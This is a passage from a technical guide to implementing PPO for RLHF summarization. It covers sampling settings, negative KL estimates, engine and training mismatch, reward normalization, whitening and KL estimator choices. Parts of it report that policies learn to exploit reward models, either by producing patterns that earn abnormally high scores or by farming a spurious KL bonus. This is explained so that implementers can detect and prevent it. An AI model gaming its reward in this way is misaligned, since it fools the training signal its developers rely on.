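The usual checks catch the missing division only when some passes divide and others don't. If the rollout pass divides and the training pass doesn't, the probability ratios before the first gradient step are 0.86, 1.32 and 2.03 for the three tokens instead of 1. If only the reference policy lacks the division, the KL divergence in the first iteration averages 0.03 per token, or about 1.6 over a 53-token summary, when it should be zero. But if every pass omits the division, all the ratios start at 1 and the KL divergence starts at 0, so both checks pass.

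To catch that last case, the student has to compare the training pass with the sampler itself. The Transformers library's generate function can return the scores it sampled from, after all its adjustments, and their log softmax should match the log probabilities from the training pass. A cruder test, which needs no library support, is to draw 10,000 next tokens for one prompt and count them. In the example, A should come up about 77% of the time, with a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points, so a computed probability of 66.5% would stand out.

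Sampling at temperature 1 avoids the problem, since dividing the logits by 1 leaves them unchanged. A student who wants to match a published run at temperature 0.7 has to divide the logits by 0.7 before computing the log probabilities.

### Truncated sampling and negative KL

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Greedy generation is the same as top-k with k = 1.

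Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reference policy gives them 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The KL divergence from the policy to the reference is

0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.25) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.15) = 0.021

A true KL divergence is never negative. PPO code usually estimates it by averaging the difference between the policy's and the reference model's log probabilities over sampled tokens, which works if the sampler draws each token as often as the policy's probabilities imply. Other generation settings can make the estimate negative. For example, if the policy gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.25, greedy generation always draws the first token and the code logs log(0.5/0.6) = −0.182. Top-k sampling with k = 2 draws the first token 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%, and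 the logged average is −0.046.

The reward subtracts β times this number, so a negative value turns the penalty into a bonus. With β at 0.15, greedy generation adds 0.027 per token to the reward, or about 1.45 over a 53-token response, while the scores of the 6.9B reward model described earlier have a standard deviation of about 1.9. The bonus also grows as the policy becomes less certain. If the policy's probabilities flatten to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, greedy generation produces the same text, but the logged difference falls to −0.405 and the bonus more than doubles.

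PPO treats rewards as fixed numbers, so it has no direct gradient towards a flatter distribution. Training can still increase the bonus indirectly, because responses that pass through contexts where the policy is less certain than the reference earn more reward, and the update makes those responses more likely.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* describes the same problem. The policy can spread out its probabilities until the top-k tokens are less likely than under the reference policy, but the sampler still picks them. According to the FAQ, exploiting this is often much easier than learning the reward function, and the bonus can grow large enough to far outweigh the score.

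A negative log difference on a single token is normal, and half the tokens in the example have one even with proper sampling, but the average over a batch should be positive. If tokens are treated as independent, the average over 15,000 of them has a standard error of about 0.002, so a correct run would log a value close to 0.021. A batch average that stays below zero for several iterations indicates a fault, and the generation settings are the first thing to check.

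Changing the KL estimator can hide the symptom. One common alternative is nonnegative on every token. Under greedy generation, its logged value would be 0.018, which is close to the true 0.021 by coincidence. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, this estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution whose log probabilities the code passes in. For other tokens, it is still nonnegative but does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

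Truncation also has a recognizable effect on the probabilities. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a token drawn with top-k, the full-softmax probability divided by the sampler's probability equals the total probability of the k tokens kept, so this ratio can't exceed 1. With k = 2 in the example, the sampler's probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375, and the ratio is 0.8 for both tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the ratio is between 0.9 and 1. Truncation can be distinguished from rounding differences because it only lowers the ratio, while rounding produces values on both sides of 1.

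A student could keep top-k and correct for it by storing the set of allowed tokens at each position and applying the softmax only to that set in all later passes. The set must stay fixed after rollout, because a sampled token that fell outside a recomputed top-k would have zero probability. PPO doesn't need truncation, so turning it off is simpler than storing these sets.

### Minimum length, repetition penalties and defaults

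A minimum length works by banning the EOS token until the response is long enough. Suppose that early in a response the policy gives EOS a probability of 0.5 and the reference policy gives it 0.1, while the other tokens have the same relative probabilities in both. With EOS banned, the two models have the same next-token probabilities. The code still logs log(0.5/0.9) = −0.588 for every token, because the policy puts more probability on the banned token than the reference does. With β at 0.15, ten such tokens add a bonus of 0.88 to the reward. The *Training FAQ* also lists minimum length as a cause of negative KL, but it describes a policy that gives EOS a very low probability and the other tokens high ones, which would make the logged difference positive.

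Copying only part of the 2023 sample code can cause a related problem. The code sets the minimum and maximum number of new tokens to the same value to get responses of fixed length. It also removes the EOS token from the model's configuration, so the library has no token to ban. If a student copies the length settings but leaves EOS in the configuration, the sampler can never produce EOS. The EOS trick then gives every response a score of −1, and the policy can learn nothing from the scores.

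Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The Transformers library divides a positive logit by the penalty and multiplies a negative one by it. With a penalty of 1.2, a logit of 2 becomes 1.67, and token A in the temperature example falls from a probability of 0.665 to 0.587. The effect on GPT-2 is far stronger because its logits are large negative numbers. The logits printed in the 2023 post range from about −26 to −133. A logit of −35 becomes −42, which divides the token's unnormalized probability by about 1,100. For GPT-2, a penalty of 1.2 therefore nearly bans repeating any word, including the many words from the prompt that a summarizer needs.

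The training pass would have to reproduce this adjustment separately at every position, since the set of tokens already seen grows as the response does. If it doesn't, the log probabilities will leave out the repetition penalty that was applied during sampling. For PPO, the penalty should be set to 1, which turns it off. If the policy then repeats itself, the reward model can give those responses low scores and training can reduce the repetition.

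Many students never chose the settings that cause these problems. The Transformers library generates greedily unless the caller turns on sampling, in which case it has long used a default top-k of 50. Many chat models also come with a configuration file that can supply the temperature, top-p, top-k or repetition penalty if the student leaves them out. It is therefore safer to pass every value explicitly and print the model's generation configuration before training.

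For PPO, Hugging Face recommends sampling with top-k at 0, top-p at 1 and minimum length at −1, which turns off all three restrictions. The FAQ suggests returning to these values whenever the KL divergence goes negative. Its example also uses EOS as the padding token, which has the drawbacks described earlier. The current PPO trainer has a temperature setting but none for top-k or top-p, so there are fewer settings to get wrong than in a loop where the student calls the generate function directly.

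The value that turns off top-k sampling depends on the program generating the text. According to a comment in the configuration file of the training library nano-verl, it is 0 for Hugging Face's generation code and −1 for vLLM, a program built for fast generation.

### When the generating code and the training code disagree

Even when every setting is correct, the sampler and the training code can assign different probabilities to the same token. Large projects usually generate text with an engine such as vLLM and compute gradients with separate code. Both load the same weights, but they group and order the arithmetic differently and round at different points.

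Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that, on a 32B model, the engine gave some tokens a probability of 1 when the training code gave them 0. They also had to modify their version of vLLM because it did not return the adjusted probabilities it sampled from. A student who takes log probabilities directly from an engine should check whether they account for the temperature.

PPO's probability ratio does not correct for this mismatch. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) explain in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* that training code normally recomputes the rollout log probabilities itself, so the ratio's numerator and denominator come from the same implementation. Every ratio therefore starts at 1, even when the engine sampled from a somewhat different distribution.

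The remedy from Yao and colleagues multiplies each token's update by a weight

wₜ = min( π_old(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ), C )

where μ is the probability under the engine, π_old is the training code's probability for the same weights, and C is a cap. If the engine gave a token 0.5 and the training code gives it 0.4, the weight is 0.8. If the numbers are 0.01 and 0.05, the uncapped weight would be 5, and a cap of 2 limits it. A token with an engine probability of 1 and a training probability of 0 drops out of the update. OpenRLHF and verl, among other libraries, have adopted the method.

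Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, argue that the number format is the root cause of the mismatch. Bfloat16 (BF16) uses 7 of its 16 bits for the fraction, while FP16 uses 10, so the next number each can represent after 1 is 1.008 in BF16 and 1.001 in FP16. On a 1.5B model, they measured a mismatch over whole responses that was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16, and the BF16 mismatch grew with response length.

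They then trained the 1.5B model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound training method should teach it to solve nearly all of them. GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% accuracy in one library and 84% in another before it collapsed. The capped weights raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but those runs collapsed too. Applying one weight to each response, and dropping responses whose weight exceeded a threshold, prevented the collapse and reached 95%. Switching both generation and training to FP16 reached 99% without any correction. FP16 covers a narrower range of numbers than BF16, so small gradients round to zero. To prevent this, the training code multiplies the loss by a large factor and divides the gradients by it afterwards, which the major frameworks do automatically.

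Ke and colleagues show that precision is only part of the explanation. They trained four Qwen-family models with 1.5B to 8B parameters, using vLLM for generation and Hugging Face's code for training. In BF16 with default settings, all four improved and then collapsed. Keeping 32-bit intermediate results in only the training code's position encoding prevented the collapse in every run. Yet at fixed weights, that change reduced the measured KL divergence between the two implementations by only 3% to 22% in the three models tested. A separate test with the 1.5B model used PyTorch's compiler, which merges operations and so changes where rounding happens. Training was stable when both implementations or neither used the compiler, but collapsed when only one did. Agreement between the two implementations therefore seems to matter in its own right, although the runs cover one model family and two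 mathematics datasets.

The mismatch does not always ruin a run. *Relax* (2026) reports an average gap in token log probability of 0.0122 with BF16 and 0.0016 with FP16 on a 4B model. The BF16 run took about 30 steps to reach a positive reward and the FP16 run took 15, but the final rewards were nearly the same.

### Whether this affects a student on one GPU

All of these training results come from models writing long solutions to problems, mostly with GRPO, and the total mismatch grows with response length. For the 1.5B model, Ke and colleagues measured a KL divergence between engine and training code of about 0.00065 per token. That adds up to 6.7 over a response of 10,240 tokens, the limit in their training runs, but only 0.035 over a 53-token summary. None of these studies tested short responses scored by a learned reward model, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that rounding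 is unlikely to have broken a student's summarization run.

A student who generates with the same Hugging Face model that is being trained avoids most of the problem. Some rounding differences remain because generation handles one token at a time, while the training pass handles the whole row at once. To remove the mismatch completely, Ke and colleagues had to use the same model code for generation and training, along with special arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on batch size. For a model the size of GPT-2, running everything in 32-bit arithmetic is practical and makes the remaining differences tiny. Qi and colleagues found that BF16 training was also stable with 32-bit generation, though generation was nearly three times slower than in 16-bit.

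The usual reason to use a separate inference engine is speed. In *Sample-Efficient RLOO via Off-Policy Rollout Reuse* (2025), a Stanford course project with a 0.5B model, generation took up most of the training time. The project saved time by reusing each batch for several updates, and it computed the rollout probabilities with the same model it used to compute the gradient.

With vLLM, the student should recompute the rollout log probabilities in the training code, copy the new weights to the engine after every iteration, and record the average absolute difference between the two sets of log probabilities. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends measuring the single worst token by half the squared difference in log probability, which is large whether the engine or the training code gives the higher probability. Qi and colleagues found that the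 mismatch grew before every collapse, so its trend is worth watching as well as its level.

The size of the gap also helps distinguish rounding from a wrong setting. In BF16, an average gap near 0.01 is consistent with the *Relax* measurement. In the three-token example, sampling at temperature 0.7 and scoring at temperature 1 gives an average gap of 0.20, about 16 times as large. A gap of that size in the first iteration, before the engine's copy of the weights can be out of date, most likely comes from the temperature, truncation or a penalty.

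## Reward normalization and whitening

The scale of the reward scores needs attention because the reward model's loss leaves their zero point arbitrary. Huang and colleagues trained four 2.8B reward models that differed only in random seed. The average score on the validation data was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds. The spread of scores within each model was much more consistent, averaging 1.36 and varying by 0.2 between seeds.

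Implementations adjust reward scores in several ways, and the names for these adjustments overlap. Lambert uses "normalization" for bounding scores between 0 and 1. The 2023 post uses it for giving scores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the 2024 paper uses it for shifting only the mean. A student therefore has to check the formula behind a setting, not just its name.

| Operation | When it happens | What the code computes | Effective β |
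|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and bias | Once, before PPO | (score − μ) / σ | β × σ |
| Centering | Once, before PPO | score − mean score of reference responses | β |
| Running normalization | Every iteration, before the KL penalty | (score − running mean) / running σ, often clipped | β × running σ |
| Reward whitening | Every batch, after the KL penalty | (reward − m) / s + m, for each token | β |

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and m and s are those of the per-token rewards. Advantage whitening is a separate step after GAE.

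### A gain and a bias, set once

The 2019 code gives the reward model a gain g and a bias b, so that it returns g × score + b. These are chosen to give the rewards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the raw scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the rewards have mean gμ + b and standard deviation gσ, so g = 1/σ and b = −gμ.

As Huang and colleagues describe it, the code first sets the gain g to 1 and the bias b to 0. It then uses the original pretrained model to generate responses to prompts from the target dataset, scores them, and calculates g and b from the scores. It does this before and after reward-model training to keep the scale the same throughout.

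The reset is easy to overlook. Suppose the first pass sets the gain to 0.5, and after training the raw scores have a standard deviation of 4. If the old gain is still active during the second pass, the measured standard deviation is 2, so the new gain is set to 0.5 when it should be 0.25. The scaled scores then have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.

The validation scores of the 6.9B reward model in the 2024 paper have a mean of 4.783 and a standard deviation of 1.912, which would give g = 0.523 and b = −2.50. A summary with a raw score of 4.5 would then get −0.15, so a reader could tell that it is slightly below average without knowing the raw mean.

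### Dividing the scores changes beta

The KL penalty doesn't pass through the gain. Once the code has divided the scores by σ, PPO maximizes

score/σ − β · KL = (1/σ) (score − σβ · KL)

where KL is the summed log difference over the response. The factor 1/σ in front applies to everything and doesn't affect which responses are best. Inside the brackets, the original score now competes with a penalty whose coefficient is σβ. The 2024 paper uses β = 0.05 and leaves the scores undivided. If a student kept that β but divided the scores by the deviations of the paper's reward models, the effective coefficients would be as follows.

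| Reward model | Deviation of scores | Effective β at a nominal 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.657 | 0.083 |
| 2.8B | 1.361 | 0.068 |
| 6.9B | 1.912 | 0.096 |

These figures are approximate because the deviations come from summaries in the validation data, and a policy's own summaries may vary more or less. Under the same setting, the penalty would still be about 40% stronger in the 6.9B run than in the 2.8B run, which would make a comparison between model sizes misleading.

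The conversion also matters when copying β from a published run. The 2019 code starts β at 0.15, with scores that have a standard deviation of 1, and adjusts it later. With the 1B reward model of the 2024 paper, a β of 0.05 on undivided scores is equivalent to 0.03 on the 2019 scale, a fifth of the 0.15 starting value. Combining β = 0.15 with undivided scores, or β = 0.05 with divided ones, therefore reproduces neither setup.

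Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 can have a much larger effect. Scores from the 6.9B model ran from about −3.0 to 11.8, so subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range of 14.8 turns a β of 0.05 into an effective 0.74. The policy would then probably stay very close to the reference policy and its scores would hardly rise, which looks like the effect of a learning rate that is too low.

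Dividing the scores also removes a meaning that the reward model's loss gives them. On the original scale, a one-point lead means a 73% chance that a person would prefer the response. After division by 1.912, it means an 87% chance. These percentages are rough because the reward models in the 2024 paper are not perfectly calibrated. Even so, with undivided scores, a given β still sets roughly the same required improvement in preference per unit of KL for any reward model.

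### Centering and the fixed score of −1

In its 2020 summarization study, OpenAI shifted the reward model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries had a mean of 0, and Huang and colleagues did the same. They ran the reward model over the fine-tuning dataset, averaged the scores of the reference summaries, and set the bias of the model's output layer to minus that average. Adding the average instead of subtracting it doubles the offset. A second pass over the reference summaries reveals this mistake, because their scores should now average 0.

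Adding a constant offset to every score doesn't change which response is better, but it distorts early updates if the value head starts by predicting zero. Every response then looks better or worse than expected by the size of the offset, and GAE spreads this error unevenly across tokens. With λ at 0.95, an offset of 4.8 adds 4.8 to the advantage of the last token in a 53-token response but only 0.33 to that of the first. Subtracting the batch mean from the advantages can't remove this difference between positions. The value head eventually learns the offset.

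If the code gives unfinished responses a fixed score of −1, the zero point matters throughout the run, because −1 is a penalty only if finished responses usually score higher. Samples in the 2024 paper, all scored by a 6.9B reward model, show that the rule can instead raise a response's score. For a Reddit post about getting someone out of one's head, the fine-tuned 1B model wrote a short summary that ended properly and scored −3.4. Without its EOS token, it would have received −1, a gain of 2.4 points. The human reference summary scored −1.7, so it would have gained too. Plain Pythia rambled on without ending and scored −6.7, which the rule would have raised to −1.

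Centering reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a policy's scores were normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.912, about 30% of finished responses would score below −1, compared with 16% at a standard deviation of 1. A newly fine-tuned policy may do worse than the references, which would raise the share. Even so, the policies in the 2024 paper learned to end every summary, so a fixed score of −1 for unfinished responses can work when rewards are centered but not divided by their standard deviation.

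With an uncentered reward model, giving unfinished responses a fixed score of −1 may penalize or reward them, depending on how finished responses score. If finished responses average 4.8, unfinished ones score almost six points lower. If finished responses average −5, the policy gains four points by never stopping, and the mean score will rise towards −1 while the number of EOS tokens falls. Before training, you can generate one batch and count how many finished responses score below −1. If more than a few percent do, the fixed score should be lower.

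The order of operations also matters. If the code first gives an unfinished response a reward of −1 and then normalizes using the mean of 4.783 and standard deviation of 1.912, the reward becomes −3.0, whereas if it normalizes first, the reward stays at −1.

The effect of the penalty that Hugging Face's trainer subtracts doesn't depend on the reward model's zero point, but its strength depends on how spread out the model's scores are. A penalty of 1 is 0.73 standard deviations for the 2.8B reward model and 0.52 for the 6.9B one.

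### Running normalization and clipping

A gain set before PPO describes the scores of the starting policy. As training changes the responses, the mean and spread of their scores change too. Running normalization keeps up by updating both statistics during the run, and it often comes with clipping:

new score = clip( (score − running mean) / running σ, −δ, δ )

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tested this with a 7B policy trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant. Without such measures, the policy learned to produce particular patterns that received abnormally high reward scores, and the distribution of scores developed a long tail. Human and GPT-4 judges did not find the responses better. Clipping directly limits the reward a response in that tail can receive.

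Zheng and colleagues found that dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, without centering or clipping, made no difference to the training curves. Normalizing and clipping the rewards did make training more stable. With a loose clipping limit, the policy changed more and reached higher rewards in the second half of training, but these didn't translate into better results in human evaluation. A tight limit of δ = 0.3 looked stable for a while, but its metrics kept drifting upwards, which suggested a later collapse. They recommend a loose limit combined with other constraints on the policy, especially the KL penalty. Their final recipe normalizes and clips scores using the historical mean and variance, then adds the KL penalty.

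A limit of 0.3 clips 76% of the scores if they follow a normal distribution, so most responses receive either −0.3 or 0.3 and the policy learns little more than whether each one scored above or below average.

The experiments provide limited evidence. Zheng and colleagues mostly used a random subset of the Chinese training data and did not train every variant to its best result. They compared training curves, but they warn that reward is a poor guide to quality. The curves do show that clipping slows the drift towards abnormal scores, which is useful when the reward model is easy to exploit.

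Running normalization has two side effects that can confuse a student. First, the effective β follows the running deviation, so if the deviation falls from 1.9 to 1.0 during a run, the KL penalty loses almost half its strength even though the β setting hasn't changed. Second, the logged reward curve can look flat even when the run is working, because subtracting the current batch's mean makes the average normalized score exactly zero in every iteration, and a historical mean eventually catches up with any improvement. Hugging Face advises that the total reward should keep rising in a healthy run, but this applies to raw scores, which the code should log before normalizing.

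Other projects differ on whether to normalize rewards at all. *OpenRLHF* (2024) lists reward normalization among measures for stable PPO training but gives no comparison with and without it. In *VinePPO* (2024), a correct solution earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. The code normalizes the advantages but not these rewards, because their range is already well defined. The project also tried a reward of −1 for truncated responses and saw no improvement, perhaps because a truncated solution would usually count as incorrect anyway. A learned reward model has no such natural scale, so *VinePPO* doesn't settle whether to normalize rewards when training a summarizer. Lambert's 2025 textbook treats normalization and whitening as implementation choices and doesn't rank them.

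### The whiten function, line by line

Whitening works on the per-token rewards, after the KL penalty is already in them. The function in the 2019 code, which both of Huang's write-ups reproduce in PyTorch, takes an array of values and an option called shift_mean:

1. It computes the mean m and the variance v of the whole array.
2. It subtracts m from every value and multiplies the result by 1/√(v + 10⁻⁸). The tiny constant prevents a division by zero when all the values are equal.
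3. If shift_mean is false, it adds m back to every value.
4. It returns the new array.

PyTorch's `rsqrt` returns one over the square root, so multiplying by the `rsqrt` of the variance divides by the standard deviation. A commenter on the 2023 post thought the code should divide by `rsqrt`, which would multiply by the standard deviation instead. In the post's example, that would shrink the standard deviation from 0.26 to 0.07, when it should become 1.

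The option's name is confusing. Both write-ups describe setting it to true as shifting the mean back, but the code restores the mean when the option is false. The name is easier to understand as "let the mean move to zero". The 2019 code sets the option to false when whitening rewards and true when whitening advantages.

TensorFlow and PyTorch compute variance differently by default, which changes the whitened rewards. For the nine rewards 1.2, 1.3, ..., 2.0, the squared distances from the mean add up to 0.6. TensorFlow divides this sum by 9 and gets 0.0667, while PyTorch divides it by 8 and gets 0.0750. If whitening adds the mean back after rescaling, the first reward, 1.2, becomes 0.051 with TensorFlow's variance and 0.139 with PyTorch's. Passing `unbiased=False` to PyTorch's variance function makes the results match.

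This difference rarely matters outside a unit test with a handful of numbers. The two standard deviations differ by 6% with nine values, but by only 0.004% with 512 responses of 24 tokens each. If whitened rewards are off by several percent on a real batch, the error likely has another cause.

Padding is a more likely problem. The printed function has no mask, which works for fixed-length responses. When summaries vary in length, the zeros at padding positions are included in the mean and variance, and whitening gives those positions nonzero rewards. GAE's backward recursion may then carry those rewards into the advantages of the real tokens.

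The 2019 code whitens rewards separately in each minibatch, so a response's whitened reward depends on which other responses share its minibatch. The 2023 reproduction uses a single minibatch per iteration, so it needs to whiten the rewards only once per iteration.

### Why whitening may have shortened the summaries

In their 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues trained summarizers of all three sizes with and without reward whitening. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 chose these over the human-written reference summaries less often. Among summaries of similar length relative to the reference, the two versions of the 6.9B model performed about equally well.

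Win rates in these experiments generally rose with summary length. The paper leaves open whether GPT-3.5 is biased toward longer summaries or longer summaries are better. The lower win rate with whitening therefore seems to come mostly from shorter summaries, so it is weak evidence that whitening makes the summaries worse apart from their length.

Huang and colleagues don't explain why whitening shortened the summaries. The arithmetic of the function suggests a possible cause, though this explanation isn't from the paper and remains untested. Rearranging the whitened reward gives

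(r − m)/s + m = r/s + m (1 − 1/s)

Whitening rewards subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. This is equivalent to dividing each reward by the standard deviation, which only rescales it, and then adding the same constant, −mean/std, to every token's reward. For example, if a 53-token response has a score of 4.5 on its last token and no KL penalty, the mean reward is 0.085 and the standard deviation is 0.612, so the constant is about −0.139. Each additional token therefore lowers the response's total reward by about that amount.

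The effect is clearer in two summaries from the same batch that both score 4.5, one with 20 tokens and the other with 53. The table gives the sum of each summary's rewards under four treatments, again without a KL penalty.

| Treatment of the rewards | 20 tokens | 53 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Whitened, mean restored | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Whitened, mean left at zero | 2.77 | −2.77 |
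| Divided by the deviation only | 6.13 | 6.13 |

The reward model gave the two summaries the same score, but after whitening, the shorter one's reward is 1.47 higher. The gap is larger if the whitened rewards are left with a mean of zero. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean produces no gap.

The value function can learn to predict the constant and cancel it when all responses have the same length, as in the 24-token style tasks for which OpenAI wrote the code, because every response then receives the same total penalty. In summarization, response length varies because the policy determines when to stop. A response that ends earlier than the value function predicted receives a smaller total penalty than predicted, so its advantage goes up and the update favors stopping early.

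The constant can become positive when the mean reward is negative. For example, a score of −3.4 over 53 tokens gives a constant of +0.075, which rewards the policy for writing more. Very high scores can also make it positive by raising the standard deviation of the rewards above 1, which takes a score above about 7.3 for a 53-token response. If the explanation is right, whitening should shorten summaries mainly while average rewards are moderately positive. Logging m(1 − 1/s) alongside the average length would test this, as would rerunning with division alone and checking whether summaries return to their former length.

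Reward whitening has little benefit. It multiplies the score and the KL penalty by the same factor, so it doesn't change the effective β, and whitening the advantages later removes that factor from the policy loss. It does change the scale of the value loss, but adjusting that loss's weight in the total can compensate. The 2024 paper marks reward whitening as optional, and Hugging Face leaves it off by default. For a student summarizing Reddit posts, the simplest choice supported by a working run is to center the scores on the reference summaries and skip both the division and the whitening.

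### Tests for the reward scale

The sum check from the three-token example works on single responses only before whitening, because whitening with the mean restored preserves the total over the whole batch but not the sum for each response.

One way to check for hidden rescaling is to set the value predictions to zero, multiply all the reward model's scores and β by 10, and recompute the whitened advantages, which should not change. If they do, the code is normalizing or clipping the scores, or adding a constant such as the −1 penalty for a missing EOS token. Using a batch in which every response finished rules out the EOS penalty.

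## The KL penalty: sign, estimator, placement and coefficient

PPO's reward combines the score with the KL penalty. The penalty takes only a line or two of code, but with most mistakes in those lines, the program still runs and the score still rises.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

For a prompt x, the KL divergence from the policy to the reference policy is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

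where the sum runs over every possible response y. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10¹¹³ different responses of 24 tokens, so no program can add up all the terms. Code instead averages the log ratio over a batch of sampled responses.

Write d for the log difference on a single token:

d = log π(aₜ|sₜ) − log π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three ways of turning this difference into an estimate:

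k1 = d

k2 = d² / 2

k3 = e^(−d) − 1 + d

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the true divergence. k1 is unbiased by definition. k3 adds e^(−d) − 1 to k1 and is also unbiased, because e^(−d) is the reference probability divided by the policy probability, which averages 1 over tokens sampled from the policy. The added term is large when d is low, so it cancels some of the noise in k1, and it keeps k3 from going below zero. k2 is biased, but only slightly when the two models are close.

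Here are the three estimates for the response ", he would", with the log probabilities used earlier.

| | "," | " he" | " would" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.3315 | −0.0426 | 0.6351 | 0.2610 |
| k2 | 0.0549 | 0.0009 | 0.2017 | 0.2575 |
| k3 | 0.0616 | 0.0009 | 0.1650 | 0.2275 |

The sums are similar, but three tokens are far too few to tell which is closest to the true divergence. Schulman tested the estimators using ten million samples on pairs of normal distributions, for which the exact divergence is known. The table gives each estimator's bias and the standard deviation of a single sample as multiples of the true divergence.

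| | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Deviation, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

When the distributions are close, k1 needs about 40,000 samples for a standard error of 10%, while k3 needs about 200. At a divergence of 0.5, k1 needs 400 and k3 needs 289, so k3 loses most of its advantage.

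Schulman concludes that k3 seems strictly better than k2, but language models can produce k3 values that almost never occur with the similar normal distributions he tested. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference policy gives it 0.1, k1 is −4.6 and k3 is 94.4. The policy samples that token about once in a thousand draws, but its k3 value then dominates the batch average. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured the problem on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive movie reviews. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute k3's bias to numerical instability. However, they applied k3 to the log ratio of the whole response, which makes the exponential far larger than in the usual token-by-token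 version, so the result overstates the risk for most training code.

### Why k1 is often negative

Even in correct code, k1 is negative on many tokens. Each model's probabilities sum to 1, so a policy that raises the probability of some tokens must lower the probability of others, and it will still sometimes sample tokens whose probability it lowered.

The total of d over a whole response can also be negative. In the three-token vocabulary from the discussion of truncated sampling, the policy's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the reference policy's are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, so d has a mean of 0.021 and a standard deviation of 0.207. If the tokens are independent, the total over a 53-token response has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so about 23% of responses have a negative total even when the program is correct. The average over 512 responses has a standard error of 0.07,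 so it should stay positive.

Negative values of d also help keep the policy close to the reference. Because the code subtracts the penalty, a negative d gives the policy a small bonus for picking a token it has come to underuse. Clamping negative values at zero or taking their absolute value removes this pull towards the reference.

### The sign

With β at 0.15 and a score of 0.4, subtracting the KL penalty gives the rewards from the first worked example, while adding it gives different but equally plausible-looking numbers.

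| | "," | " he" | " would" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty subtracted (correct) | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.305 | 0.361 |
| Penalty added (wrong) | −0.050 | −0.006 | 0.495 | 0.439 |

The 2023 post by Huang and colleagues gives the per-token reward as beta times the log difference, omitting the minus sign. This is almost certainly a slip in the text, because the post also says that the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the original model, and the objective of Ziegler and colleagues subtracts the penalty. Anyone who copies the printed formula will reward the policy for moving away from the original model.

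Variable names can cause the same error. `logprobs` holds the reference policy's values in the post's example, but the policy's values in PyTorch's function for PPO rewards. The post's example stores the policy's values in `new_logprobs`, and PyTorch's function stores the reference policy's values in `ref_logprobs`. Code that combines the two conventions may subtract in the wrong order, which flips the sign of d.

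A flipped sign is hard to see in the training curves. In the first iteration every d is zero, so the correct and flipped signs give identical rewards. After that, the reward still includes the score, so the score can keep rising while the KL divergence also rises. A rising KL doesn't by itself indicate a bug. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert shows a GRPO run of a 7B model with β at zero in which the KL rises and then wanders, and he calls the curve healthy. The KL rises faster with the wrong sign, but a student on a first run has nothing to compare it with.

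Two checks catch the error. The first sums each response's rewards before any whitening and compares the batch average of these sums with the average score. When the average KL is positive, the summed rewards should average less than the score, as 0.361 is less than 0.4. The second compares the rewards with the output of PyTorch's function, an independent reference that should return the correct row of the table when given the score, β and the two lists of log probabilities.

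The other check tests the whole loop. The student sets every score to zero, uses the fine-tuned model as the policy and the plain pretrained model as the reference, and trains for a few dozen iterations. The KL starts above zero and should fall, because the penalty is now the only source of reward. If it rises, the sign is wrong. If it moves up and down without a trend, the penalty is probably not reaching the policy. β hardly matters in this test, because whitening the advantages removes the scale of the rewards.

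### A stored number without a gradient

The code computes the penalty once per iteration, when it processes the rollout, and keeps it fixed through all the gradient steps on that batch. The post's wording can mislead here too, because it states that the KL penalty "becomes" the new difference in log probabilities after the first gradient step, as if the code recalculated it within the iteration. The new difference enters the rewards at the next rollout, with newly sampled responses.

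Recalculating the penalty at every gradient step would change the advantages mid-update, while the value function's targets still came from the old rewards. It also tends to let gradients into the rewards by accident. To prevent this, the code should compute the penalty with gradients turned off (`torch.no_grad()` in PyTorch). If the code leaves them on at rollout time, PyTorch usually stops with an error about going backward through the same graph twice. If it leaves them on while recalculating the penalty for each minibatch, no error appears, and the extra gradient goes into the policy update.

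The KL penalty has no gradient of its own, but it restrains the policy through the advantage, which is lower for a token followed by more penalty than the value function predicted. Mathematically, this gives the correct gradient of the KL divergence, which some popular alternatives do not.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

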